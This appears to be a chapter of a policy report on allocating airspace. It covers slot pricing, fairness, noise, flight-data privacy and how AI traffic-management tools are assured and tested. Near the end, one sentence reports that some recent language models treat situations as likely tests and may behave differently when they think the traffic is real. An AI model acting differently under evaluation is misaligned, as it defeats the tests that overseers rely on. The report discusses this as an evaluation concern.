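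Tokens can also help people agree on a single plan. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) models managers of airspace sectors who trade tokens to persuade one another to accept a reroute, while a regulator steers the bargaining with something like a tax. In the model, the managers reliably reached agreement, and the strength of the tax determined the relationship between efficiency and the speed of agreement. A regulator could use this method to coordinate neighboring control centers, but it doesn't determine which airline gets the last slot.

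### Whether the case for pricing holds

The argument for charging for airspace holds only if bids reflect what flights are worth, wealth does not decide the outcome, no company can distort the market, and the public has the right to sell access.

A well-designed auction can get companies to bid what a flight is truly worth to them when there is only one round. This is harder over many rounds, because each bid reveals something about a company's future plans, which it has good reason to keep confidential. Even a truthful bid reflects only the flight's value to the bidder. A clinic moving routine blood samples may bid less than a restaurant chain, even though the public would rather have the samples arrive on time.

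Many of the people Seuken and colleagues interviewed worried that rich companies would win everything. The paper argues that a company can be rich without valuing a particular flight highly. A parcel company earns cents on each delivery, so it has little reason to outbid a wedding photographer. This argument is persuasive for an established market but less so for a new one, where a well-funded company may accept losses for years to drive out competitors.

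Market power is the most serious objection. In the two-slot example, suppose keeping C out of the area is worth $8 to B. B bids $10 for one slot and $8 for the other, wins both and pays $11, the amount A and C would have gained. B ends up $7 ahead instead of $6, and one slot stays empty. The value of actual flights falls from $17 to $10, although the auction worked as designed. B and C could also pay A to stay away, which would cut the price from $4 to nothing. A regulator would need to limit how many slots one company can hold, cancel unused ones and watch for collusion before relying on prices.

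Public ownership of airspace can support arguments both for and against charging for its use. US law gives the federal government sovereignty over the nation's airspace, but it also gives citizens a public right to travel through it. A charge could respect both if it applied only where flights crowd one another out and the proceeds went back to the public. When access is allocated for free, private parties can still end up selling it. After Spirit Airlines went bankrupt in 2026, JetBlue won the bidding for 22 slots at LaGuardia at $58.5 million, or about $2.7 million each, as Pham and colleagues recount. That money presumably goes to Spirit's creditors rather than to the public, which gave the slots away.

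Pricing therefore looks most defensible for commercial drones and air taxis in a few crowded places, with limits on market share and no charge when there is room for everyone. For airlines, credits or better trading within the existing rules would cause less disruption and might bring much of the same benefit.

### The flight cuts of November 2025

During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, air traffic controllers worked for more than a month without pay. From 7 November the administration cut airline flights by up to 10% at 40 busy airports. A week later, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to ask how the administration had chosen the 10% figure, how each airport was staffed, and how commercial passengers were being ranked against nonessential private flights. They accepted that safety risks needed urgent attention, but questioned the 48-hour notice and the lack of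 consultation.

Cutting every airline's flights by the same percentage is a form of proportional sharing. It is easy to announce and check, but it treats airlines less evenly than it seems to. Under a 10% cut, an airline with 200 daily flights at an airport can drop the 20 that inconvenience its customers least. An airline with two daily flights can't drop a fifth of a flight, so it must either lose one, which is half its service, or be exempt from the cut.

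Cutting flights by the same percentage at every airport is harder to defend, because staff shortages differ from place to place. If one tower lacks a quarter of its controllers and another is fully staffed, cutting both by 10% does too little at the first and causes needless cancellations at the second. The question about private flights was also a good one, because if the cuts spared them, a business jet with four people on board could use capacity that an airliner with 150 had given up. The government had two days to act, so an imperfect percentage may have been the only workable rule, but it could have published its reasons and a date for replacing the rule.

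### Airline schedules and SMART

The dispute over SMART concerns a milder intervention. On 20 October 2026 Bedford denied that the FAA intended to "nationalise" airline schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*. He said the agency would use the software to "provide recommendations to the airlines on their own schedules" and reduce conflicts between them. Airlines compete partly on departure times, so even advice to leave at 8:20 instead of 8:00 affects their business.

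Voluntary advice leaves airlines in charge, but some have more reason to follow it than others. If the airline with the twelfth of the 42 evenly spaced arrivals moves that flight to a quieter hour, each of the 30 flights behind it lands about 1.7 minutes sooner, saving 51 minutes in all. If the airline operates half of those 30 flights, it gets half of the benefit. If it operates none of them, it bears the whole burden of moving and its competitors get all the benefit. Every airline would prefer that another one move, and small airlines have the least reason to volunteer.

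The FAA could spread the burden among airlines by rotating its requests or by giving credits to those that agree. It could also make the advice harder to refuse, such as by delaying the flights of airlines that decline, but then the denial would no longer mean much. The agency should therefore say in advance what happens to an airline that declines.

So far it has published only average savings, which *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports as 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per rerouted flight. An average over rerouted flights can't show which airlines benefited or whether other flights waited longer as a result.

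### Noise and people who file no request

The parties considered so far all want to fly, but residents under the route also bear some of the burden of flights and have no part in the allocation. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (2024) describes the aim of fairness in traffic planning as sharing benefits and burdens among all participants, and residents have a good claim to count as participants.

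Counting the harm from noise can change who should fly. In the two-slot example, suppose B's route crosses a dense neighbourhood and causes $8 of noise harm, while A and C cause $1 each. Subtracting that harm leaves net values of $3 for A, $2 for B and $6 for C, so the slots should go to A and C, even though B is still the highest bidder. An auction can reach that result if the regulator subtracts each flight's noise cost from its bid and charges the winners for the harm.

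The harm is hard to measure, and a careless method could be unjust. If the regulator estimates it from falling house prices, a flight over expensive homes will seem more harmful than the same flight over cheap ones. An efficient allocator would then send traffic over poorer districts. The regulator could avoid this by counting each person's disturbance equally, with extra weight for schools, hospitals and sleeping hours.

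Distributing noise raises the same choice between measures as distributing slots. Suppose 120 delivery flights a day can be routed over four parallel streets, each with 200 homes. A single route puts all 120 flights over one street, while four routes put 30 over each. If the regulator counts homes with more than 50 flights a day, the single route affects 200 homes and the four routes affect none. If it counts homes with more than 20, the single route still affects 200, but the four routes affect all 800. A regulator trying to protect the worst-off street would spread the flights out, while one trying to keep the number of affected homes low might concentrate them.

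Operators and their software should not decide by default how flights are spread across streets, because concentrating flights on the shortest route is usually cheapest for operators. An elected body, such as a council, could cap the flights over each street before the allocator divides up the capacity. With a cap of 40 flights a day, 120 daily flights that would otherwise follow one street would need three, and the council would have to explain the new flights to residents of the other two.

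## What flight data reveals and who may see it

A council that caps flights over a street needs to know how many drones pass over it. The records behind that count can also show which houses get deliveries, when the delivery company is busy and where its pilots are. Households, delivery companies and pilots therefore have different things to protect, although arguments about who may see such records often treat privacy as one interest.

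### Residents, customers and companies

*People on the ground* live under the route and may have nothing to do with the flight. *Pilots and customers* take part in the flight, and its records contain their personal details. *Operators* want to keep competitors from learning trade secrets, such as how much they sell and where.

| Group | What an allocator needs | What it could infer | Who else may receive the data |
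|---|---|---|---|
| People on the ground | Population density, noise limits and places to avoid, but no names | Who was outdoors, if someone keeps camera footage | Operators and anyone they share footage with |
| Pilots and customers | Where and when each flight starts and ends, and a way to reach the pilot | Home addresses, habits, perhaps an illness | Traffic service providers, regulators, bystanders with a receiver |
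| Operators | Routes, times and priority, plus the cost of delay if slots have a price | Sales by street, busiest hours, plans to expand | Competing providers and the allocator's supplier |

Suppose a pharmacy's drone visits the same house every fourth Tuesday. The flight plan contains no name, but the pattern suggests that somebody there takes regular medication. A neighbour under the route may worry about the drone's camera, and a rival pharmacy would like to know how many such trips there are. Deleting the footage helps the neighbour, and keeping the flight plans from the rival protects the pharmacy, but the patient is still exposed because a bystander can watch the drone arrive.

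Airlines face a version of the third problem with SMART because its builder, Air Space Intelligence, also sells them software. They have good reason to ask what stops information about one airline from influencing a product sold to another.

### What crewed aircraft broadcast

Most aircraft in busy US airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, altitude, speed and an identifying code about once a second. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) notes that the signal is unencrypted. Anyone with an inexpensive receiver can pick it up, and volunteers around the world pool what they receive on tracking websites. The code can be traced to the aircraft's registration and often to its owner's name.

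Encrypting the signal would be difficult because every nearby aircraft, including foreign ones, has to read it at once. Tens of thousands of aircraft would therefore need the key, and a key shared that widely wouldn't stay secret for long.

The FAA offers aircraft owners two partial protections against tracking. Under its Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed programme, owners can ask for their aircraft to be hidden on public websites that use the FAA's data feed, but websites that rely on volunteers' receivers can still show them. The second protection is the Privacy ICAO Address, which *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security, describes as a temporary code that the civil registry does not assign to the owner. This works better against distant trackers than local observers, who can still see the registration number painted on the aircraft. If only one business jet is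 based at a small airport, a local observer will also soon recognise it when a jet leaves there under a new code.

### The fight over billing by ADS-B

More than 100 US airports have joined PlanePass, a programme that uses ADS-B and other data to identify aircraft and bill their operators for landing fees, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). Florida, Montana and Louisiana have restricted the practice for at least some private aircraft.

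The ALERT Act, an aviation safety bill, would restrict the use of ADS-B data. The House of Representatives passed it by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, after the midair collision near Reagan National Airport. Section 105, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would bar anyone from using ADS-B data "to identify aircraft for the purpose of obtaining revenue" from the owner or operator without consent. Airports could still charge for landings. The section would also extend to state, local and tribal officials a limit that already applies to the FAA. As Ryan (2026) explains in *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*, these officials generally could not open a civil investigation based on ADS-B data alone.

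Supporters argue that a safety device should not be used against the people who install it. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a Senate hearing in May that ADS-B was never meant for collecting fees. The argument is weak where the law requires a transmitter, but much stronger where owners have a choice. The FAA's proposed right-of-way rule for drones depends on owners of light aircraft choosing to broadcast, and using those broadcasts to charge landing fees gives owners a reason not to.

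Airports and the group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy oppose the ban. The group says the ban could hinder the collection of taxes and fees, and calls it a tax break for "the jet-set". But the Congressional Budget Office expects the lost revenue to be small. The group also commissioned a poll in which opposition rose from 25% to 49% after respondents heard arguments for and against. This shift shows that opinion on an unfamiliar subject changes easily, but it is weak evidence about whether the policy is sound.

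Section 105 is oddly narrow as a privacy measure. A website could still publish a pilot's every flight using the same signal that an airport could not use to bill the pilot $20. Banning one source of data also encourages the use of others. *Kissimmee Proposes Cameras After ADS-B Billing Ban* (Ryan, 2026) describes the Florida city's plan to install cameras that identify aircraft and to raise landing fees for aeroplanes.

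The Senate's competing bill, the ROTOR Act, contained no such ban. Airport groups had helped defeat an attempt to add one in committee, according to *Airport Alert*, a bulletin from the American Association of Airport Executives. Negotiators announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026, but both chambers still have to vote on it. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) lists the agreement's main terms but does not mention billing, so it is unclear whether section 105 survived.

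The agreement does settle a more serious argument about secrecy. The armed forces had been using an exception for "sensitive government missions" to fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, but special missions would keep an exception. That seems right, because hiding a training flight gains little and puts other pilots at risk.

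### Remote ID by radio and by network

Remote ID works roughly like a number plate for drones, but it also reports location. The US rule requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and speed, and the location of the control station from take-off to shutdown. *Remote Identification Trajectory Coverage in Urban Air Mobility Applications* (2023) points out that an observer can therefore follow a drone live or analyse its path afterwards. A nearby phone with a suitable app can usually read the signal. It shows the drone's identifier but not the owner's name, which the FAA keeps in a registry closed to the public.

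The pilot's location is the most sensitive item. An officer can use it to find someone flying dangerously, but an angry stranger can also use it to find a teenager flying legally. If the pilot is in their back garden, it also reveals their home address.

*Broadcast* Remote ID sends the data by radio to anyone in range. *Network* Remote ID sends them over the internet to a service provider, which passes them on to permitted users. The provider can show the police more than it shows a passer-by, and it can log each request. Network Remote ID also creates a central record of where everyone flew, and it stops working when the drone's connection fails. The FAA first proposed to require both kinds but dropped the network requirement from its final rule. Europe's U-space uses network Remote ID, although many European drones must broadcast too.

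Neither kind proves who is flying. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that an attacker could fake an identity, and describes a basic trade-off between transparency and privacy in how much a drone should disclose. It also finds that regulations have not yet adopted a standard form of Remote ID that protects privacy.

### What the court decided in RaceDayQuads

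Drone user Tyler Brennan and his drone shop, RaceDayQuads, argued that the US rule amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. Rupprecht Law's *RaceDayQuads LLC v FAA Lawsuit Challenging Drone Remote Identification Regulations* records that their arguments covered flights over a person's own property. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2022), rejected the challenge in July 2022. It reasoned that people nearly always fly drones in public view, so showing the location of a drone and its operator during flight violates no reasonable expectation of privacy.

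The ruling is narrow. Brennan sued before anyone had enforced the rule against him, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in all circumstances, according to *DC Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*, by the law firm Wiley. The judges left room for an operator to sue later over a particular use of a drone, in a passage that Inside Unmanned Systems quotes. They also relied on the fact that the rule does not give officials or private parties general access to non-public personal data, or provide for storing Remote ID signals for later searches.

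The rule doesn't set up a government archive, but that offers less protection than it seems to, because a company could put receivers on rooftops, record every drone in a city and sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations. A court might treat months of drone records similarly, especially if they showed deliveries to one home, but the court in *RaceDayQuads* did not decide that question.

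### Europe's two sets of rules

Article 8 of the U-space regulation (Regulation 2021/664) requires a network identification service. Its messages contain the operator's registration number, the drone's serial number, position, height, course and speed, any emergency status, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Other traffic service providers, air traffic control and the competent authorities may receive them. The general public may receive only what European and national rules treat as public, so other laws determine what a resident can see.

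The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. A company must have a legal ground for using such information, collect no more than its purpose requires, and delete it when that purpose ends. It generally can't reuse the information for an incompatible purpose. A delivery route that ends at a house can identify a customer even if it contains no name, so a traffic service provider that receives the route to prevent a conflict should not use it to advertise to the household.

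The GDPR protects people's personal data and mostly doesn't cover a company's sales figures, so operators have to rely on trade secret law and contracts between providers to keep those figures confidential. A provider could comply with the GDPR by removing every personal detail from its records, but a competitor might still be able to use the remaining totals to decide which suburb to enter next.

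### What competing providers learn from flight intents

The shared index used near Dallas shows only who holds a flight plan in an area, but providers then exchange the blocks of space and time that each plan covers. If a block reaches down to a garden, it indicates a delivery there.

If one company made half of the roughly 130 daily flights at a shared site and its rival received all of that company's flight plans, the rival would collect about 2,900 plans in the 45 days before it normally has to delete them. It could use them to estimate which streets receive the most deliveries, at what hours, and how quickly the company turns its drones around. Nothing suggests that Wing or Flytrex has done this, but both would have a commercial reason to.

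Providers need the plans for safety, so the best protection is to control how they use them later. The common rules could forbid commercial analysis of a rival's plans, bar sales staff from seeing them, and require providers to delete most plans soon after landing. Logging requests would also help identify companies that ask about streets where they have no flights, and those companies should have to explain why.

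### Hiding a delivery address

Suppose a provider publishes a delivery's endpoint as a circle instead of an exact address. The number of homes inside is the area of the circle multiplied by the density of homes:

N = πr²d

With 1,000 homes per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 8 homes, and one with a radius of 150 metres covers about 71. The larger circle hides the customer much better but occupies nine times the area.

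The extra area matters if the allocator reserves it. Suppose each square kilometre gets ten deliveries an hour at random addresses, and each delivery reserves its circle for three minutes. Two reservations clash if their circles overlap and they start within three minutes of each other. A new request then has about a 3% chance of clashing with an existing reservation if the circles have a 50-metre radius, and about 25% if the radius is 150 metres. The allocator could move many of those requests by a few minutes, but the delays would grow with traffic.

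The provider can avoid this loss of capacity by showing other providers the 50-metre block that the drone needs and showing the public the 150-metre circle. This hides the exact address from the public, but competitors still learn it to within eight homes.

The provider must also shift the circle at random, because a circle always centred on the home hides nothing, however large it is. But if the provider chooses a new shift for every delivery, an observer can collect the circles and find the area they share. After five deliveries to the same address, that area averages only about 12% of one circle, or roughly nine homes. The provider should therefore choose one random shift for each address and reuse it, or instead publish the square of a fixed map grid that contains the address.

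A fixed radius fails in the countryside as well. With 20 homes per square kilometre, the 150-metre circle covers about 1.4 homes, and covering 71 would take a radius of more than a kilometre. It makes more sense to specify a minimum number of homes than a distance.

Publishing less precise flight data protects against people who collect thousands of addresses from a distance, a threat that grows as deliveries become common. Someone on the street can still see the drone arrive or read its Remote ID.

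### How well the technical remedies work

| Remedy | What it hides | Cost to safety or capacity | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Where an aircraft is now | None if only the public copy is late | Some past FAA feeds to tracking companies |
| Coarser data | The exact address or time | None in a public copy, large if the allocator reserves the extra space | Common in statistics, unproven for live drone plans |
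| Short-lived identifiers | That two flights belong to the same operator | Small if the authorities can look up the owner | Privacy ICAO Addresses on crewed aircraft |
| Encrypted comparison | Everything except whether two plans conflict | Computing time, and harder monitoring | Research designs |
| Differential privacy | Whether one flight or customer is in a total | Unsafe for live positions | The 2020 US census, with little record in air traffic |

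*Delayed release* helps aircraft owners who fear being followed. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can be five kilometres away after three minutes, so an old position is of little use to a pursuer. Delay doesn't help customers, because the data still show where they live, and it makes it harder for residents to identify a drone overhead.

Short-lived identifiers replace a permanent serial number with one that changes, perhaps for each flight. *UAV Traffic Management* describes a design by Alsoliman, Rabiah and Levorato in which only the authorities know who the pilot and operator are. It also splits the flight plan into slices, so that a drone can prove it has permission for the area it is in without revealing the rest of its route. This would protect a travelling surveyor quite well but do little for a hobbyist who always takes off from the same garden, because the location reveals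 who is flying even when the identifier changes.

*Encrypted comparison* would let two providers find out whether their plans overlap without revealing them to each other. Each would divide its route into small cells of space and time. If each cell covers 50 metres and one minute, a five-kilometre route that reserves each 50-metre stretch for three minutes produces 300 cells, few enough for a computer to compare in encrypted form.

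The answers can reveal a flight's location, because a rival could file false plans and note which ones conflict. If a delivery is somewhere among 400 squares, the rival can file a plan over half of them, then over half of what remains, and find the right square within nine attempts. Charges for cancelled plans would discourage this, as they discourage speculative filing. Providers would also need to see real positions as soon as a drone left its blocks, since nobody can tell from an encrypted "yes" which way to turn. The method deserves a trial with real traffic, but operators shouldn't depend on it yet.

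*Differential privacy* adds random noise to published statistics. Formally, a method M has this property if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy because each record has less influence on the result. For a simple count, the standard random noise has an average size of 1/ε. If a street has 900 flights in a month and ε is 0.5, the published figure is off by two flights on average, which hardly affects a study of aircraft noise. Hiding a customer who orders up to five times a month takes five times as much random noise, or about ten flights, which is still only around 1% of the total. Monthly figures like these can be protected with little loss of accuracy, so privacy is a poor reason for an operator or an agency to release nothing.

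### When navigation footage becomes a record

Some drones use cameras to navigate and to check that a landing spot is clear. Residents have little to fear from these cameras if the software discards each image within seconds, but more if it keeps them. At a height of 60 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view captures a strip 120 metres wide. Over a five-kilometre trip, that covers 0.6 square kilometres, or about 600 homes at the density used above, of which only one ordered anything.

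An operator might want to keep footage to investigate an accident or to train its software. Accidents justify keeping the images from a few flights. Training is harder to justify because the residents didn't agree to it and get nothing in return, so the operator should at least blur people and windows before storing the images. The operator should not be able to sell footage or hand it over in bulk just because the drone needed a camera to land.

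### The case for public access

Residents need flight data to check whether an operator respects a noise cap. Researchers need it to test fairness, such as whether SMART's time savings go mainly to large airlines. Journalists have used aircraft records to report on public officials' travel and on surveillance flights. Governments and companies may prefer not to release such information, so access can't depend entirely on their goodwill.

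Safety is another reason to give outsiders access to flight data. According to the findings in the ALERT Act, US investigators concluded that the FAA had failed to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data before the Washington collision. They also listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations as a contributing factor. Outsiders with the data might have spotted the danger.

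These uses need different data. A resident needs to know which company is flying over the street and how often, but not the customers' addresses. A researcher comparing airlines needs data on individual flights but can usually wait a month for it. A journalist following an official's use of a government jet needs to identify the aircraft, which totals with added noise would not allow. For airliners and government aircraft, a public history of individual flights is easy to justify. For delivery drones, the public should get counts by operator, street and hour, and accredited researchers could see more if they promise not to identify customers.

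The risk of stalking is the best argument against making the history of private flights public. Publishing the data after a short delay reduces part of that risk, but a person with a violent former partner may need stronger protection than a company that wants to keep its executives' trips private. A programme that treats both requests alike will probably give the company too much protection or the person too little.

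### The case for police access and its limits

If a drone appears beside a runway or over a prison yard, an officer needs to know within minutes whether it has permission and where the pilot is. Remote ID can give the pilot's location at once. An officer with a good reason should also be able to get the owner's name from the registry quickly, because waiting for a court order would give the pilot time to leave. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Remote ID Ruling for FAA in RaceDayQuads Suit* (2022) notes that due process and other constitutional requirements still apply when officials disclose non-public data under the rule's exception. Officials should also be careful because a broadcast identifier can be faked and doesn't by itself prove who was flying.

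Searching stored records is a different power. Suppose police investigating a burglary ask for records of every drone flight near the scene over six hours. At 13 flights an hour, they would receive about 78 records, and almost none of the customers would be connected with the crime. A request for six months of deliveries to one address would concern fewer people but could reveal the residents' medicines, habits and absences from home.

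Both searches should require a warrant that limits the place, the time and the kind of data. In a kidnapping or another immediate danger to life, police could act first and justify the search to a judge afterwards. Each request should include an officer's name and a case number, so someone can later check whether the emergency was real. The restrictions also have to cover data that police buy, or a department could avoid the warrant by paying a company with receivers on its roofs.

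## What must be shown before an allocator is used

A noise cap or a priority tier doesn't protect anyone if the software applies it wrongly, so an agency needs evidence that an allocator is fit for its stated use before real flights depend on it. Gathering this evidence is called *assurance*.

### Meeting the specification and having the right one

*Verification* means showing that software does what its specification requires. *Validation* means showing that the specification is right, so that a system that follows it will be safe and, for an allocator, fair.

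Software can pass verification and still contribute to deaths if its specification doesn't suit the situation. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, killing two people. The aircraft's designers had made reverse thrust available only once both main landing gears carried weight, to stop pilots from using it in the air. The aircraft touched down on one side in a crosswind, and the second gear took nine seconds to follow, so the software, working as specified, delayed reverse thrust.

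An allocator can fail in the same way without hurting anyone. A program that minimises the airlines' total cost would remove all six of the regional carrier's flights in the earlier runway example and still pass every test against its specification. To find the problem before approval, an agency could run the program on a year of past traffic and count how many of each airline's flights it moves. If an airline with 14% of the arrivals has 40% of the moved flights, an official should have to defend the program's weights or change them.

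### Why learned models strain the older methods

Developers of hand-written aviation software follow standards such as DO-178C for aircraft and DO-278A for ground systems. They break each requirement into smaller ones, trace the code back to them, and test more thoroughly where a failure would do more harm. For the most critical aircraft software, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The drone conflict check has three conditions (overlap on the ground, in height and in time) and finds a conflict only if all three hold. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time.

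This method doesn't work well on a learned forecasting model. Training sets the thousands or millions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and nobody can identify which ones deal with thunderstorms. Running every line of its code proves little, because a single forecast may use nearly every line.

The training data partly replace a written specification. If an airport had three runways open throughout the training data, the model may overestimate capacity when one closes. A code review won't find this error because it comes from the data rather than the code.

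Good average results can also hide failures in rare conditions. Planners need traffic forecasts most on storm days, for example. If storms affect 5% of days and all of a model's bad forecasts fall on those days, a model that forecasts well on 99% of days is still wrong on a fifth of storm days.

Statistics can limit how far a test result is likely to mislead. If developers test a model on n cases drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error rate differs from the true one by no more than

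√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. Narrowing it to 0.01 points would take 184 million cases. Other formulas give tighter limits when errors are very rare, but all of them hold only if future traffic resembles the test cases, and traffic can change overnight with a new airline schedule or a closed runway.

For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators usually look for a rate of about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft, so engineers also rely on careful design and independent back-ups. A lower standard can be enough for a planning tool because controllers and collision avoidance systems can still catch its errors before they cause an accident.

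### EASA's process, step by step

EASA has the most detailed published method for learned models. A tool that predicts how many aircraft will enter each sector and suggests reroutes would go through it roughly as follows.

The applicant first describes who will use the tool, for what, and under which conditions. EASA calls the range of conditions the *operational design domain*. It might cover high-altitude sectors, all seasons, traffic up to 20% above today's, and weather data no more than ten minutes old. *Flying* reported before SMART's launch that the tool would at first have a similar limit, focusing on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. The applicant also classifies the tool by how much authority its user keeps, and assesses what happens if it fails.

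The applicant must next show that the data are accurate and cover the whole domain, including rare cases. Developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set held back until the end. If the 14:00 traffic from one storm goes into the training set and the 14:05 traffic from the same storm goes into the test set, the test is less reliable because the model was trained on nearly the same traffic. Dividing the data by whole days or whole storms avoids this.

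*Learning assurance* then covers the training. EASA draws the process as a W because developers verify the model twice. They check the trained model against its requirements, convert it into the software that will run in service, and check it again. The second check matters because conversion may round the model's numbers, and a small change can turn a forecast of 14 aircraft into 15, the sector's limit.

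EASA wants *explainability* for two audiences. Engineers and investigators need to find out why the model produced a result, while planners need a reason short enough to use, such as "sector full from 17:10 because of storm detours". A plausible reason generated after the model has chosen a route can mislead, because it may leave out what drove the choice. Developers should therefore change the stated cause and see whether the recommendation changes with it.

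Finally, the applicant plans *monitoring* in service. Software checks whether the inputs are within the approved domain and warns the user when they aren't. If the weather feed is 40 minutes old and the limit is 10 minutes, the planner should learn that before reading the forecast.

In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into regulatory material with a proposal on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at levels 1 and 2, and EASA took comments on it until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to fit these provisions into the rules for particular parts of aviation. The June 2026 guidance on level 3 is still a draft.

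The process has demanding requirements for data and engineering but is much less specific about fairness. An applicant could document every step and still have no official answer on whether the allocator should aim for equal burdens or proportional shares. Someone has to decide this before engineering work starts.

### American plans, the joint standard and the EU AI Act

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods rather than a list of requirements. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. An agency can test and approve a fixed version of a model, but a model that updates itself every night may no longer be the one the agency tested. The roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing aviation safety rules. It also warns against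 treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it.

Both regulators expect industry standards to supply much of the detail. SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly preparing a standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Its first edition concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It would suit a traffic forecast but would help less with an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator, a common research approach to automatic control.

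Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only indirectly to products under EU aviation safety law. Article 108 requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. The requirements include risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. The article covers rules for air traffic management as well as aircraft, so the Act would affect an allocator mainly through EASA's proposals.

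Under this arrangement, a manufacturer does not have to satisfy two regulators with different tests. The drawback is that a tool used only to share out delays might not count as a "safety component", even though unfair delays are the harm an allocator is most likely to cause.

### Checking every case: ACAS X

The strongest evidence comes from proving that a system can't do something, or from checking every case. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS, shows how much can be verified this way.

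Its designers describe an encounter by a state s, which includes the difference in height, the vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft's paths cross. For each state and each possible instruction a, a computer works out the expected cost Q:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate penalty, which is very high for a near-collision and low for disturbing a crew unnecessarily. P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′, and the last term is the penalty from then on, assuming the best instruction a′ is always chosen. The designers calculate these totals beforehand and store them in a table. In flight, the equipment looks up the state and chooses the instruction with the lowest expected total penalty.

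Because the table is finite, researchers can examine it. Jeannin and colleagues (2015) proved which instructions would keep two aircraft apart, given assumptions about how quickly and strongly pilots respond. They compared the result with the table in a development version of ACAS X and found states where the table's instruction was unsafe by their theorem. The developers could investigate those cases before any airline used the system.

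The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Katz and colleagues (2017) wrote a program called Reluplex to check whether the networks had certain properties for every input in a given range. One property was that a drone turns sharply right when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. They proved several properties, found a case that violated another, and ran out of computing time on one more. Each network had 300 units, and traffic forecasting models may be thousands of times larger.

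An allocator's options also multiply quickly as the number of flights grows. There are about 27 million ways to choose which seven of 42 flights to move, and a computer can check them all. Choosing 20 flights out of 100 gives about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations, which would take 17,000 years to check at a billion a second.

It is more practical to prove a few properties that must always hold. A short hand-written program could reject any plan that overfills a sector or puts a parcel ahead of an ambulance, whatever model produced the plan. Engineers can verify that program with the older methods. The drone system near Dallas already has this structure, since every new route must pass the same overlap check. But nobody can prove that a plan is fair until officials have defined fairness precisely enough to check.

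### Simulation with artificial controllers

Simulation can cover situations too complicated for proof. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of UK airspace, a detailed computer model based on real traffic. Its researchers use the model to train and test AI agents that instruct aircraft as a controller would.

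The project's most useful idea for regulators is to test agents on the simulator exercises that trainee controllers take, with human instructors judging the agents' performance. An instructor can notice problems that a count of conflicts would miss, such as an agent that keeps aircraft apart but gives one pilot six instructions where two would do. Passing still wouldn't qualify an agent as a controller, because the exercises are designed for human candidates. People tend to fail in familiar ways, so an instructor who sees a trainee handle one storm sensibly can expect the trainee to handle the next one sensibly too. A learned agent might handle the first storm perfectly and then make a bizarre mistake when an aircraft type is missing from the data.

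Simulators can run a once-a-year storm a thousand times overnight, but their results depend on their designers' assumptions. In the Alaska drone trial described earlier, pilots sometimes took several minutes to acknowledge a changed plan. An allocator tested on simulated pilots who always answer in five seconds would look safer than it is.

Researchers have also tried language models as controllers. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun connected models to an air traffic simulator and gave them tools to read the traffic and issue instructions, along with a library of earlier experience to consult. The best configurations solved all but one of 120 conflicts involving up to four aircraft.

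That was impressive for models that are now far out of date, but 120 cases is a small sample. One failure in 120 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 4%. The result also slightly overstates the system's reliability, because the researchers chose the best configurations after seeing the results. A larger test would narrow the uncertainty, provided the model behaved in service as it did in the test. This evidence is weaker for some recent language models, which classify some situations as likely tests and may behave differently when they treat the traffic as real.

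### Running silently beside human planners

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the software receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Real data arrive late, contradict one another and sometimes disappear, so this test finds problems that a simulation with clean data would miss, without putting passengers at risk.

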